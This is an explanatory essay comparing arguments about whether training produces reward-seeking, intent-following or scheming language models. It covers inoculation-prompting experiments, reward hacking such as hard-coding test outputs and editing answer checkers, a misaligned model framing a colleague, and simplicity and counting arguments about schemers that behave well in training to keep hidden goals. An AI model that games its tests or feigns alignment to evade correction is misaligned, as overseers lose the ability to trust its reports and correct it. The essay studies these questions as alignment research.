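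The factor k measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose training rewards exploits in 90% of answers, and the untrained model exploits 5% of the time normally and 80% of the time when told to. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the rate with the instruction from 80% to 90%, and the same 10-point increase carries over to ordinary prompts, where the rate rises from 5% to 15%. Training without the instruction would have raised it from 5% to 90%. In the paper's toy experiments, k was close to 1 for most traits.

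The equation also predicts an observed failure. A model trained to be empathetic while being inoculated against playfulness learned neither trait, apparently because a request for playful answers already elicits empathetic ones. An inoculation prompt can block a trait that developers want to teach if it elicits that trait too.

### Do inoculated models follow instructions?

If inoculation works by teaching a model to treat exploits as following instructions, an inoculated model should exploit when asked to and not otherwise. Africa and Holmes (2026) test this fairly directly in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned three models (trained them further) on Python solutions that hard-code the expected output, with and without an inoculation prompt. Training with the prompt also included some clean examples. The table gives the share of new problems on which the models hard-coded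 the answer.

| Model | Not asked, trained without inoculation | Not asked, trained with inoculation | Asked, before training | Asked, trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

The inoculated models look much like instruction-followers. They also keep the exploit, and anyone can bring it back by typing the right request. To prevent this, Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. With this method, the rate at which Qwen used the exploit when asked fell to 29.7%, about where it had been before training, but Gemma's rate stayed at 73.7%.

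Two smaller Qwen models showed an equally clear split in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses arithmetic puzzles that a model can cheat on by editing the file that checks its answer. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included a sentence about the loophole, but almost stopped when that sentence was removed at test time. A model that simply sought reward should have kept cheating, since the checker was just as easy to fool.

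A model could also produce this pattern without any concept of what the user wants, by learning "exploit when this sentence is present" as a reflex. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises the worry that a behaviour can become tied to any fixed phrase in the training prompts, which seems to account for part of the measured benefit. The researchers couldn't determine how large this part is, and it appears to vary greatly between setups. But the instruction's meaning also matters. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much worse than instructions to exploit. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the bad behaviour gave no protection.

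Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so permission to exploit also makes it find exploits sooner. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to exploit the tests without permission also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague for a compliance violation. When the prompt said that exploiting the tests counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still exploited them, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as much as models that had never learned to exploit the tests.

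Other results are weaker. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment in which the prompt that asked the model to hack gave the highest average rate of misalignment. They say that low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several remedies on a coding task where the model can overwrite the tests and a medical conversation task that partly rewards flattery. According to Africa and Holmes, inoculation gave only partial protection on these tasks. They also report that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, so at least one developer considers it useful.

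Kohonen argues in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that developers shouldn't use inoculation against reward hacking itself, because it mostly prevents bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. That effect is the one that matters for comparing goals, since it lets a model earn the reward while remaining an intent-follower. But the permission can cover an exploit only if the developer knows about it or can at least describe its general kind, so exploits that nobody foresaw stay on the intent-follower's list. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their preliminary experiments also suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

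### What the model already does before reinforcement learning

Even complete inoculation only brings instruction-following level with reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker also earns full reward under the new prompts. The model's starting point then matters more. Reinforcement learning usually begins after assistant training, which teaches the model to answer requests helpfully. If one counts only the bits needed to change that model, following the user may need no new pointer, while wanting reward needs one. On Carlsmith's figures, this advantage is at most 50 bits, the equivalent of four exceptions.

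The head start could matter more because of what the model thinks about. The model has to process the request in every episode but reasons about its grader only in some, so reinforcement has more chances to strengthen a disposition to respond to the request.

Pretraining alone doesn't seem to supply that disposition. Wichers and colleagues instructed the base version of Qwen 2, which has had no assistant training, to exploit the tests, and none of their instructions led it to do so. They attribute this to the model not following instructions. Pretraining gives a model the concept of what someone is asking for, and assistant training makes it act on that concept.

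Pretraining does seem to affect how models respond to exploits. The Llama models that exploited tests without permission may have become worse in unrelated ways because they already associated cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended that view in debates. After reinforcement learning, though, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

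A stubborn association of this kind didn't keep the models from learning to exploit. In the runs where they learned to, they were exploiting nearly 100% of the time by the end, after at most 24 training steps. The setup was extreme, since the prompt hinted at the exploits and every test was wrong, which made the rate of disagreement 100% instead of 2%. At that rate, a head start worth a few exceptions was too small to prevent exploiting.

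The size of the head start may also differ between models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. EleutherAI suspects the choice of model, because Qwen 3 models tended not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to another, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

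## The case that unrelated long-term goals are shorter than either

Maximizing reward and fulfilling the user's wishes are each one specific goal, while a schemer can have nearly any goal that concerns what happens after training. If training favours simpler goals, it might therefore produce a model with whichever long-term goal takes the fewest bits to describe, instead of either of these.

Hubinger made this argument in the talk that Kirk objected to. He was explaining why he expects schemers by default, and he barely discussed reward-seekers. But the argument counts as much against reward-seekers as against models that follow intent.

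### The one term that varies

Hubinger considered training with high and with low path dependence. If path dependence is low, similar training runs reach much the same simple solution whatever happened early on, so one can compare finished models without considering how training produced them. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, which the description-length argument assumes.

He also assumed that developers keep adding tasks that catch any model whose goal is slightly off. In the limit, every remaining model understands exactly what the developers want and behaves perfectly in training, so they all get the same score.

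He described these models with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Suppose God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he is committed to studying it and doing whatever it says. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it strictly to stay out of hell. A model like Jesus has the developers' aim written out in its weights, a model like Luther has a pointer to that aim, and a model like Pascal is a schemer.

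Hubinger's sum for the length of each model has three terms:

length of model = length of world model + length of optimization procedure + length of goal

The optimization procedure is the part that chooses actions. Since he gave every candidate the same first two terms, only the goal matters to the comparison. He doubted that real networks divide this neatly, but used the picture because it is concrete enough to analyse.

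The Jesus model's goal has to specify the developers' whole aim. The Luther model's goal is the shortest pointer that leads to the right thing in every training case, and finding one is harder than it sounds. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. That rule is short, but it fails if a human raises the duckling. The schemer's goal can be the simplest thing it could want over the long term. Making the developers' aim more complicated lengthens the first two goals but not the schemer's, so past some level of complexity the schemer's goal should be the shortest.

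In 2022, an audience member asked Hubinger whether the reward signal might be easy to point to. He said it might be, but he thought a model that literally cared about the signal was unlikely, because the signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the agent's environment. He expected the simplest pointer to be to something more immediate, such as humans. Researchers have since found that some models do represent their graders, which weakens this reason.

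His point about complexity also applies less to reward than to the other rivals. Pointing to "reward" takes the same number of bits whether the grader rewards gold coins or good legal advice, provided the model already has the concept. The reward-seeker's goal stays about the same length as the task gets harder to specify, just as the schemer's does. Complicated aims can rule out models that have to encode those aims in full, but they don't favor either the reward-seeker or the schemer over the other.

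### Many schemers, or one short one

Hubinger first made the argument by counting models. There is essentially one way to want exactly what God wants, so there is one Jesus. There are several Luthers, because a Luther could point to different copies of the Bible equally well. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. If training must produce one of the models that fit, most of the candidates are Pascals, which are the schemers.

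Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that there is more than one Jesus. He wants an AI that can handle situations he would struggle to understand, and there are several ways to extend his values to those situations. Hubinger still thought there was about one Jesus, and Steiner agreed that there were far fewer of them than schemers.

The counting argument can make a class likely without making any member of it simple. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, compares this with a murder in a town of a thousand people, half of them men, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" needs only about one bit of evidence, while "a man with brown hair and a dog" needs more, but no individual man is a simpler suspect than any individual woman. Similarly, "training produces a schemer" could be a good bet because there are so many possible schemers, even if none of them runs a shorter algorithm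 than the reward-seeker. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is strongest when it doesn't rely on simplicity at all.

Suppose that 655 of the 65,536 concepts in the toy world model, about 1%, would work as a schemer's long-term goal. Suppose also that the chance of training settling on a model halves with each extra bit in its goal.

- If every label takes 16 bits, each schemer is exactly as likely as the reward-seeker. But there are 655 schemers, so the odds are 655 to 1 in their favour, and none of them is shorter.
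- If the concepts have numbered positions in random order and low numbers take fewer binary digits, "reward" sits on average near position 32,768, which takes 16 digits. The best-placed of the 655 sits near position 100, which takes 7. One schemer is now 9 bits shorter and 512 times as likely, without help from the others.
- If every schemer's goal takes 16 bits and reward takes 15, a training process that always picked the shortest goal would produce a reward-seeker. One that merely halved the odds per bit would still produce a schemer, at about 330 to 1.

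Hubinger moved from counting models to comparing the simplest member of each class, arguing that under a preference for simplicity, the simplest member approximates the whole class well. This works in the second case but fails in the third.

Counting without regard to length also goes wrong in the earlier example of dots that lie roughly on a line. Wild curves far outnumber the straight line, but the line is still favored because each wild curve takes a long description. So the number of possible schemers matters only if each one is about as short as its rivals, which depends on the length of individual goals.

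### The shortest goal in each class

Carlsmith compares the simplest goal in each of four classes of model that all earn maximum reward. In the examples below, developers have trained a model to collect gold coins.

| Class | Goal to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what the developers specified | The specified goal itself | Get gold coins on this episode |
| Wants something close to it, without thinking about training | The simplest such goal that still earns full reward | Get gold-coloured things on this episode |
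| Reward-seeker | The simplest way of wanting reward on the episode | Get reward on this episode |
| Schemer | The simplest goal that gives a reason to scheme | Maximize hydrogen over all time |

Training or the developers constrain the goals in the first three rows, and only the schemer's row leaves the choice open. But the specified goal, in the first row, can be short too. Carlsmith points out that it could be as simple as collecting coins, though people who discuss schemers often assume it is something like "act in accordance with human values". He also notes that Hubinger and several co-authors have elsewhere called "minimize next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is part of why Hubinger worries less about pretraining, where predicting text is the whole task. Carlsmith is confused about why prediction error should be much simpler than reward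 on the episode. If a language model can represent one of them simply, it is hard to see why it couldn't do the same with the other.

Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument works best when it compares only what it takes to turn an existing concept into a goal. Some concepts may be easier to convert than others, for whatever reason, and a schemer can use any of the easy ones. In his imaginary database, a suitable long-term goal anywhere in the first hundred entries would be simpler than both the specified goal and reward, which sit thousands of entries further down.

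Carlsmith concludes that the differences in length may be quite small, because if no pointer needs much more than 50 bits, a schemer can't save much more than that. How much this affects a schemer's likelihood depends on how training responds to length. If training favors short goals only because they free parameters for other uses, the reason he finds most compelling, 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a model's likelihood, a 50-bit saving would favor the schemer by about a million billion to one.

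Hubinger measured the problem in this second way. He described developers as "underwater" by the number of bits of selection they would have to add to get an honest model instead of a schemer. Ten bits might be manageable, perhaps by training several models and combining them. Ten thousand might mean redesigning the training process. He didn't know which figure was closer to the truth, though he would have been surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction. If the models differed only in their pointers, the gap could not be as large as ten thousand bits.

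### A model that wants hydrogen

Carlsmith uses hydrogen to illustrate an odd prediction of this argument. Suppose that training selects very strongly for short goals, that it favors schemers because their goals can be shorter, and that the path training takes doesn't affect the result. If "maximize hydrogen" happens to be the shortest long-term goal for a model that knows a lot of physics, training should produce a model that wants to maximize hydrogen, even if every task was about gold coins and hydrogen never came up.

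The same reasoning implies that two developers who trained similar networks on completely different tasks would get schemers with the same goal. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because he doubts that the path training takes can be ignored. In most stories about schemers, they want something related to their training, such as gold things for all time or the satisfaction of their curiosity. Human evolution gives little support to the hydrogen prediction either, since what people want has an intelligible connection to reproductive fitness, though evolution may well be path-dependent.

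A defender can reply that concepts which matter during training become simpler to use as goals. "Threat" probably strikes people as a simpler idea than "hydrogen", although hydrogen is simpler in a physicist's description of the world. This reply makes the schemer's goal more plausible, but it also strengthens the case for reward and the specified goal, since few things matter more during training.

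Suppose that training moves the hundred most-used concepts to the front of the list, in random order, and that "reward" is one of them. Specifying any of these positions takes at most 7 binary digits. If 1% of concepts suit a schemer, about one of the hundred does, and reward is as likely to come before it as after it. If 10% do, about ten of the hundred suit a schemer, and reward comes before all of them about one time in eleven. The result depends heavily on how many of the concepts a model uses in training could also serve as a long-term goal, and there is no obvious way to estimate that.

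Strong selection for short goals also undercuts the schemer's reason for scheming. In the usual story, the schemer earns high reward so that training won't change its goal. But suppose a model wants staples, and wanting hydrogen would be a shorter goal. If training keeps replacing goals until it reaches the shortest one available, the model will lose its goal even if it earns high reward, and a model that understood this would have no reason to scheme. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger suggested in discussion that such a model might still scheme, because there is some chance that it will turn out to be the model that training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model that could tell its goal wasn't the shortest would believe that.

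### What a schemer needs besides a goal

Hubinger's calculation counts only the schemer's goal toward its description length. But "over the long term" also needs specifying, much as a reward-seeker's goal needs "on this episode". Kirk also argued that extending a goal over time isn't always easy. For example, a model may have learned to start wrapping up its work near the end of a task, which has no obvious long-term version. The model also has to be able to plan far ahead, which short tasks may never have required.

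Wheaton makes a related objection about the intermediate stages in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A model whose goals reach slightly further ahead, but not far enough to make scheming worthwhile, has a competing priority that lowers its immediate reward. In pretraining, this could mean predicting the current word less accurately to do better on a later one. Training should push such a model back before it becomes a schemer. This objection is strong if models change gradually, but much weaker under strict low path dependence, where only the finished models matter.

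Carlsmith also questions whether the candidates would share an optimization procedure. The schemer's extra reasoning could take parameters as well as time, especially if the model's motives are spread messily through the network. A defender of Hubinger's view could answer that any capable agent already works out what steps will achieve its goals. A coding agent installs a package so that it can run a test to help fix a bug, and scheming might only need the same machinery with a longer chain of steps.

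In a forum discussion about whether schemers keep their goals, one participant imagined the schemer's reasoning as a chain in which it has some misaligned goal, so it should get high reward, so it behaves well. The misaligned goal takes some space to store. Training could save that space by deleting it and making "I should get high reward" the final goal, which would turn the schemer into a reward-seeker.

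Another participant replied that the shortest description of the schemer never included "I should get high reward", because this already follows from having a misaligned goal and planning with it. Making reward the goal might then add length. With a 7-bit goal for the schemer and a 16-bit pointer to reward, the two positions look like this:

| What the network stores | Schemer | Reward-seeker | Effect of switching to reward |
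|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the conclusion "get high reward" | 7 + 16 = 23 bits | 16 bits | Saves 7 bits |
| Only the goal, with the conclusion worked out each time | 7 bits | 16 bits | Costs 9 bits |

Both participants could be right about different networks. The first added that even a small penalty for extra length would add up over a million episodes that each start with the same reasoning about a hidden goal. But the penalty applies only if the network stores the conclusion of that reasoning. If it works the conclusion out each time, the pressure towards shorter descriptions favors the schemer, though the schemer needs more computation. A third participant doubted that penalties on the weights would push a model from one goal towards a simpler one at all.

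### What reward has to beat

The goal of maximizing reward has to be compared with both following the user's intent and pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. It has an advantage over following intent because the grader makes mistakes, which add about 1,409 bits to the intent-follower's description in the example with 2% disagreement. The pointer to reward could therefore be considerably longer than the pointer to the user's wishes, and the reward-maximizer's total description would still be shorter.

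The schemer gets the same help, since it is after the same score and exploits the same mistakes. Its list of exceptions is no longer than the reward-seeker's, so the two lists cancel out and only the goals and the reasoning are left to compare. Reward is the shorter option only if

length of "reward on this episode" < length of the shortest long-term goal + length of the extra reasoning it needs

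With the toy figures of 16 and 7 bits, the reward-seeker is shorter than the schemer only if the schemer's extra reasoning takes more than 9 bits. If training makes reward as short to specify as the schemer's goal, any extra reasoning makes the schemer longer. Repairing the grader doesn't change this comparison, but it shortens the intent-follower's list and makes that model competitive again.

Someone who expects reward-seekers could say that a difference of 9 bits is too small to matter. But then description length favors neither schemers nor reward-seekers. A reason to expect a reward-seeker would have to come from something else, such as the time a schemer spends reasoning from its distant goal back to its current task.

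## The case that learned behaviour contains no goal to measure

We can measure the length of a model's goal only if the model has a goal and we can tell it apart from the rest of the network. Hubinger assumes both when he gives the goal its own term in his sum, beside the world model and the optimization procedure. Some critics deny both. They think reinforcement learning builds up ways of acting, which people summarise with the word "goal". If they are right, comparing the bits in "maximize reward" with the bits in "do what the user wants" compares two summaries of behaviour rather than two parts of the network.

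### What a reward changes

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that whether the network ever comes to care about this signal is a separate question. Textbooks usually describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximize its reward, which he argues confuses what the algorithm does with what the trained model wants.

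His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: the shop is nearby, seeing friends will be fun, a slice in front of a hungry person should go to the mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had also been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", learning would have strengthened that thought too, and the person would have come to care a little more about reward itself.

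Turner then imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, mostly recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Later the AI may learn that the button changes its network. He sees no reason for it to start pressing the button, because no thought about the button has ever led to a reward. An AI that cares about clearing rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, since it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead.

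Training keeps whatever scores well, but that doesn't mean a model that aims at the score will eventually win out, because selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an AI scores exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, wanting reward and wanting rubbish in the bin do equally well.

A lookup table is the extreme case. Suppose it stores the best-scoring answer to each of 1,000 training prompts, at 200 bits per answer. It takes 200,000 bits and earns full reward on those prompts, but it contains no concept of reward or of a user. Its goal has no definite length, because the same table could be described as a reward-seeker, an intent-follower, or a thing that wants to print those thousand answers. The table would fail on any new prompt, so it is a poor picture of a trained network. But a set of habits such as "if there are tests, run them" can handle many new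 prompts, and it still needs no concept of reward.

The scope of this argument is disputed. Turner later limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a model's actions directly from the rewards they earn. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum user asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter, and notes that the writer Gwern had argued against Turner that a broad range of algorithms do optimize reward. Some algorithms, such as value iteration, are guaranteed to find the highest-reward behaviour. Value iteration keeps a table of how much future reward each situation leads to and uses those values to update the values of earlier situations. Turner replies that a person who learned this way would have to cross the world for a drug if it were rewarding enough. He thinks the guarantee doesn't apply to real agents because they never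 try most of what they could do.

Two of his other caveats matter more for language models. He had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, and he acknowledged that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more often than any task-specific habit, as Mallen later argued. Developers now train language models under both conditions. The o3 checkpoints that reasoned about their graders resemble the person who thinks about how rewarding the pizza will be.

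So the argument refutes the inference from "training used reward" to "the model wants reward", but it doesn't show that the model wants something else. Turner expected reward to be a secondary, weaker motive. He has since argued that hardcoding the answers to tests isn't the reward-seeking he doubted, because a model that does this may be finding an unintended solution to the task without caring about the score.

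### Does a network keep its goal in a slot?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues mainly against the claim that schemers are likely because so many different goals would produce scheming. Belrose and Pope parody this argument with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets almost everything else wrong. By a counting argument, the network should therefore have failed on new problems, but it generalized.

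One commenter replied that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so counting weight settings instead of functions predicts generalization correctly. That fix seems sound, but it turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument, which brings back the question of which thing's description length is being measured.

Belrose and Pope also argue against what they call goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental causes inside an AI that explain its behaviour. Under their alternative, goal reductionism, the AI learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to describe these as a goal. Belrose has called this a fallback argument for readers who still accept some form of the counting argument. It matters more against the case for reward-seeking, which doesn't rely on counting but does treat the goal as a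 separate item.

They argue first that a network with a goal slot and a general engine for pursuing whatever goal is in it would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might serve another. Training a whole network for a particular task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules, so they don't expect training to produce a goal slot.

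This argument is persuasive for a network that does one thing. It is weaker for a chatbot, which writes a sonnet for one user and repairs a database for the next. Such a system needs machinery that can take up a new target from a few words of text, and the developer wants that machinery to stay general even though this adds complexity. It doesn't follow that the machinery also contains a permanent goal of the model's own.

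Their second reason is that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. The system's explicit objective is to minimize lawsuits, but asking for more plans would turn up ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than make the planner cunning about avoiding lawsuits. The planner's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose, so the short objective alone is a poor guide to that behaviour.

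They also doubt that calling a goal "simple" adds anything. In a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, a short description just means a likely hypothesis. One would have to know which goals training tends to produce before calling any of them simple, so the argument would be circular. A defender can avoid this by fixing the language in advance, for example by counting parameters in a real network, but then has to show that training favours goals with short descriptions in that language.

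### Goals without a location

Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, where a model's thinking divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it, from "messy" goal-directedness, where final goals, steps towards them, abilities and beliefs are hard to separate. He observes that people who compare schemers with other models generally hold the engine constant and vary only the goal. This doesn't work for a messy model, because a different goal would come with different abilities and beliefs. Hubinger's first two terms would no longer cancel, and we would have to compare whole networks.

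A messy model can still behave as if it had a goal. Suppose training gives a model the habit "find whatever will check this work and satisfy it", which code, proofs and customers' emails all trigger. The habit isn't defined in terms of reward, but wherever the check is visible, the model acts as a reward-seeker would. If the habit includes searching the prompt for hints about hidden checks, the two become hard to tell apart. Their behaviour differs only when satisfying the visible check loses reward, since a reward-seeker that knew this would adapt, while the model with the habit would keep satisfying the check.

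Belrose and Pope don't reject this, and later wrote that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The remaining disagreement is whether a goal description that fits an AI has a length that affects training. A result about human preferences makes that doubtful, even for a model whose behaviour is completely known.

### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. Since people make mistakes, it would have to infer two things at once. One is a reward function, a score for each action in each situation that represents what the person wants (not a grader's score). The other is a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. A split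 of the behaviour is any pair for which

planner(reward function) = observed behaviour.

Their mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being human, so it applies to a trained model too. Take a coding model that writes correct code when the tests are sound, special-cases the number 7 when a faulty test demands it, and goes back to correct code when the prompt orders it to report faulty tests. All five of these splits produce exactly that behaviour:

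| Reward function: what the model wants | Planner: how it chooses |
|---|---|
| Code that does what the user asked | Picks the best action, but gives in to a failing test unless ordered to report it |
| Code that passes the tests | Picks the best action, but holds back when ordered to report faults |
| In each situation, 1 for whatever the model in fact does and 0 for anything else | Always picks the highest-scoring action |
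| Nothing: every action scores 0 | Ignores the reward function and does what the model does |
| In each situation, −1 for whatever the model in fact does and 0 for anything else | Always picks the lowest-scoring action |

The first two are descriptions a person might give, and they differ on which behaviour is the lapse. The other three are degenerate because one half of the pair contains a copy of the behaviour and the other half is almost empty. The third describes a perfectly rational agent, the fourth an agent that wants nothing, and the fifth an agent that fails at everything it tries.

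Occam's razor does little to rule out these degenerate splits, because they are nearly as short as any split can be. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour takes 10,000 bits, and each small instruction, such as "pick the highest-scoring action", takes 20. In the third row, the fitted reward function is that program plus one instruction, and the planner is one more instruction, for a total of 10,040 bits. The fourth row also totals 10,040. No split can take fewer than 9,980 bits, because adding the instruction "run the planner on the reward function" turns it into a program for the behaviour, which must take at least 10,000 bits. The degenerate splits are therefore within 60 bits of the shortest possible split.

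The same behaviour thus has a 20-bit goal in the fourth row and a 10,020-bit goal in the third. Measuring "the length of the goal" requires choosing a split first, and the behaviour doesn't determine which one to choose.

Length also doesn't determine whether the model is for or against something. For any split into a planner and a reward function, reversing the sign of every score and having the planner undo the reversal before it chooses leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two short instructions. A model that wants users to have correct code can then be described as one that wants them to have broken code and reliably fails to bring it about. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward function needs to run the behaviour program only once.

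Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate splits are close to the shortest, and argue without proof that the sensible split is longer because it has to specify how far each decision departs from what the person wants. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the split has to include the size of the effect for each. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what agents tend to want and how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply.

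### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into initial conditions and laws. They could instead put the entire history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, or start with an empty void and have a law that specifies everything that happens next. These splits are nearly as short as the shortest one, yet most people don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

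He also found a gap in the unproved part. The sensible split may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. In the toy figures, the 10,000-bit program might work by running the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. The sensible split would then take 9,980 bits and the degenerate ones 10,040, because each degenerate split contains the whole program. A search that tried short explanations first would reach the sensible split before the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo did not believe this was so, but he thought the paper's arguments left it possible.

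Armstrong replied that the sensible split contains more information than the behaviour alone, because it also records which actions are mistakes. He compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, which must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first, unless the second is easy to derive from the first. Nobody has found a simple way to derive people's biases from their behaviour. Kokotajlo answered that this argument assumed its conclusion. Another participant thought the sensible split was unlikely to be the very shortest when so many others were of similar length. The same participant would have been astonished if humans really had a reward in their heads that drove what they did.

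*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out one respect in which the comparison with physics fails. When two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The choice does matter for preferences, because a machine that serves a person's reward function and a machine that serves its exact negative will do opposite things, even though both predict the person equally well.

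Kokotajlo's objection weakens the claim that the sensible split must be longer, but not the proved part, which is enough to cast doubt on the argument for reward-seeking. The gap between sensible and degenerate splits in the toy example is 60 bits, and it depends on which instructions the language makes short. Carlsmith estimates that a pointer to reward and a pointer to the user's wishes differ by at most 50 bits, so the choice of language can create or remove the difference.

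His hypothesis may also fit some language models better than it fits people. When a model writes out what its grader is likely to check, lists its options and picks the one that should score best, a planner really does seem to be running on a reward function.

### Looking inside and trying new cases

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who sees only behaviour, and they give an example of how more information could help identify a goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads them can see which goal each one serves.

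This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. Researchers who examine a network face the same problem, since they supply the labels. Anthropic's steering result partly avoids the problem because it depends on what the grader representation does, not only on its label.

Many important questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without finding a goal. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope points to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. The researchers could predict, observe and correct the behaviour without locating "go right" in the weights.

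Short descriptions can predict what a model will do in untried cases, which the degenerate splits cannot. For example, "It tries to pass the tests unless ordered to report faults" predicts that the model will special-case a faulty test in a programming language it never saw in training, while "It does whatever it does" predicts nothing. We can write down several such rules before testing the model on new cases, including one about reward and one about the user's intent, and see which predicts its behaviour with the fewest exceptions. The simplicity argument then becomes a claim that a rule about the grader will predict a trained model's behaviour in new situations better than the other rules. That claim could be false, and we can test it without knowing how the network stores its motives.

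Belrose and Pope add that changing an AI's goals would have no practical consequences if its behaviour stayed the same in every possible situation. But those situations include ones that developers can't stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity to escape. A schemer and a reward-seeker might behave differently only in those situations, in which case tests would not detect the difference.

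## How the complexity of a goal could be measured in a network

Even if "it does whatever the grader rewards" predicted a model's behaviour in new situations better than any other short rule, we would still have to decide what to count before calling that goal simple. Carlsmith complains that people who argue about simplicity in trained models often don't say which kind they mean. They may mean the length of the program that the network implements, the number of parameters it uses to implement that program, or only that the goal was likely beforehand.

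### The length of the shortest program

Hubinger measures simplicity by program length, which Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. An investigator works out which algorithm a trained network implements, writes it in a language such as Python, and measures the length of the code. A network that sorts lists by swapping adjacent items would count as simpler than one that has memorised a thousand sorted lists. The method assumes that the investigator can describe what the network does more briefly than by copying out its weights, which may be false for a network made of many overlapping heuristics.

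Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea exact:

K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program and is in effect a programming language. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. For a goal, x would be a complete specification, such as a function that scores every possible action. Since the model already has a world model, the relevant quantity is the conditional version, K_U(x | world model), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal when given the world model as input. A pointer is an informal version of such a program.

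The result depends on U, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, any two universal languages U and V have a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which runs the shortest V program for x. The constant is the length of this interpreter, which theorists usually ignore because it doesn't depend on x. Carlsmith isn't sure they can ignore it when comparing goals.

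Suppose that the full description of "get reward" takes 1,000 bits in language V and that of "do what the user wants" takes 1,050. Suppose also that an interpreter between V and another language, U, takes 300 bits in either direction. That is about 38 characters of plain text, far less than a Python interpreter would need. In U, "get reward" can then take anything from 700 to 1,300 bits and "do what the user wants" anything from 750 to 1,350. The invariance theorem therefore allows reward to be anywhere from 650 bits shorter to 550 bits longer in U, so its 50-bit lead in V doesn't show which goal is simpler in U.

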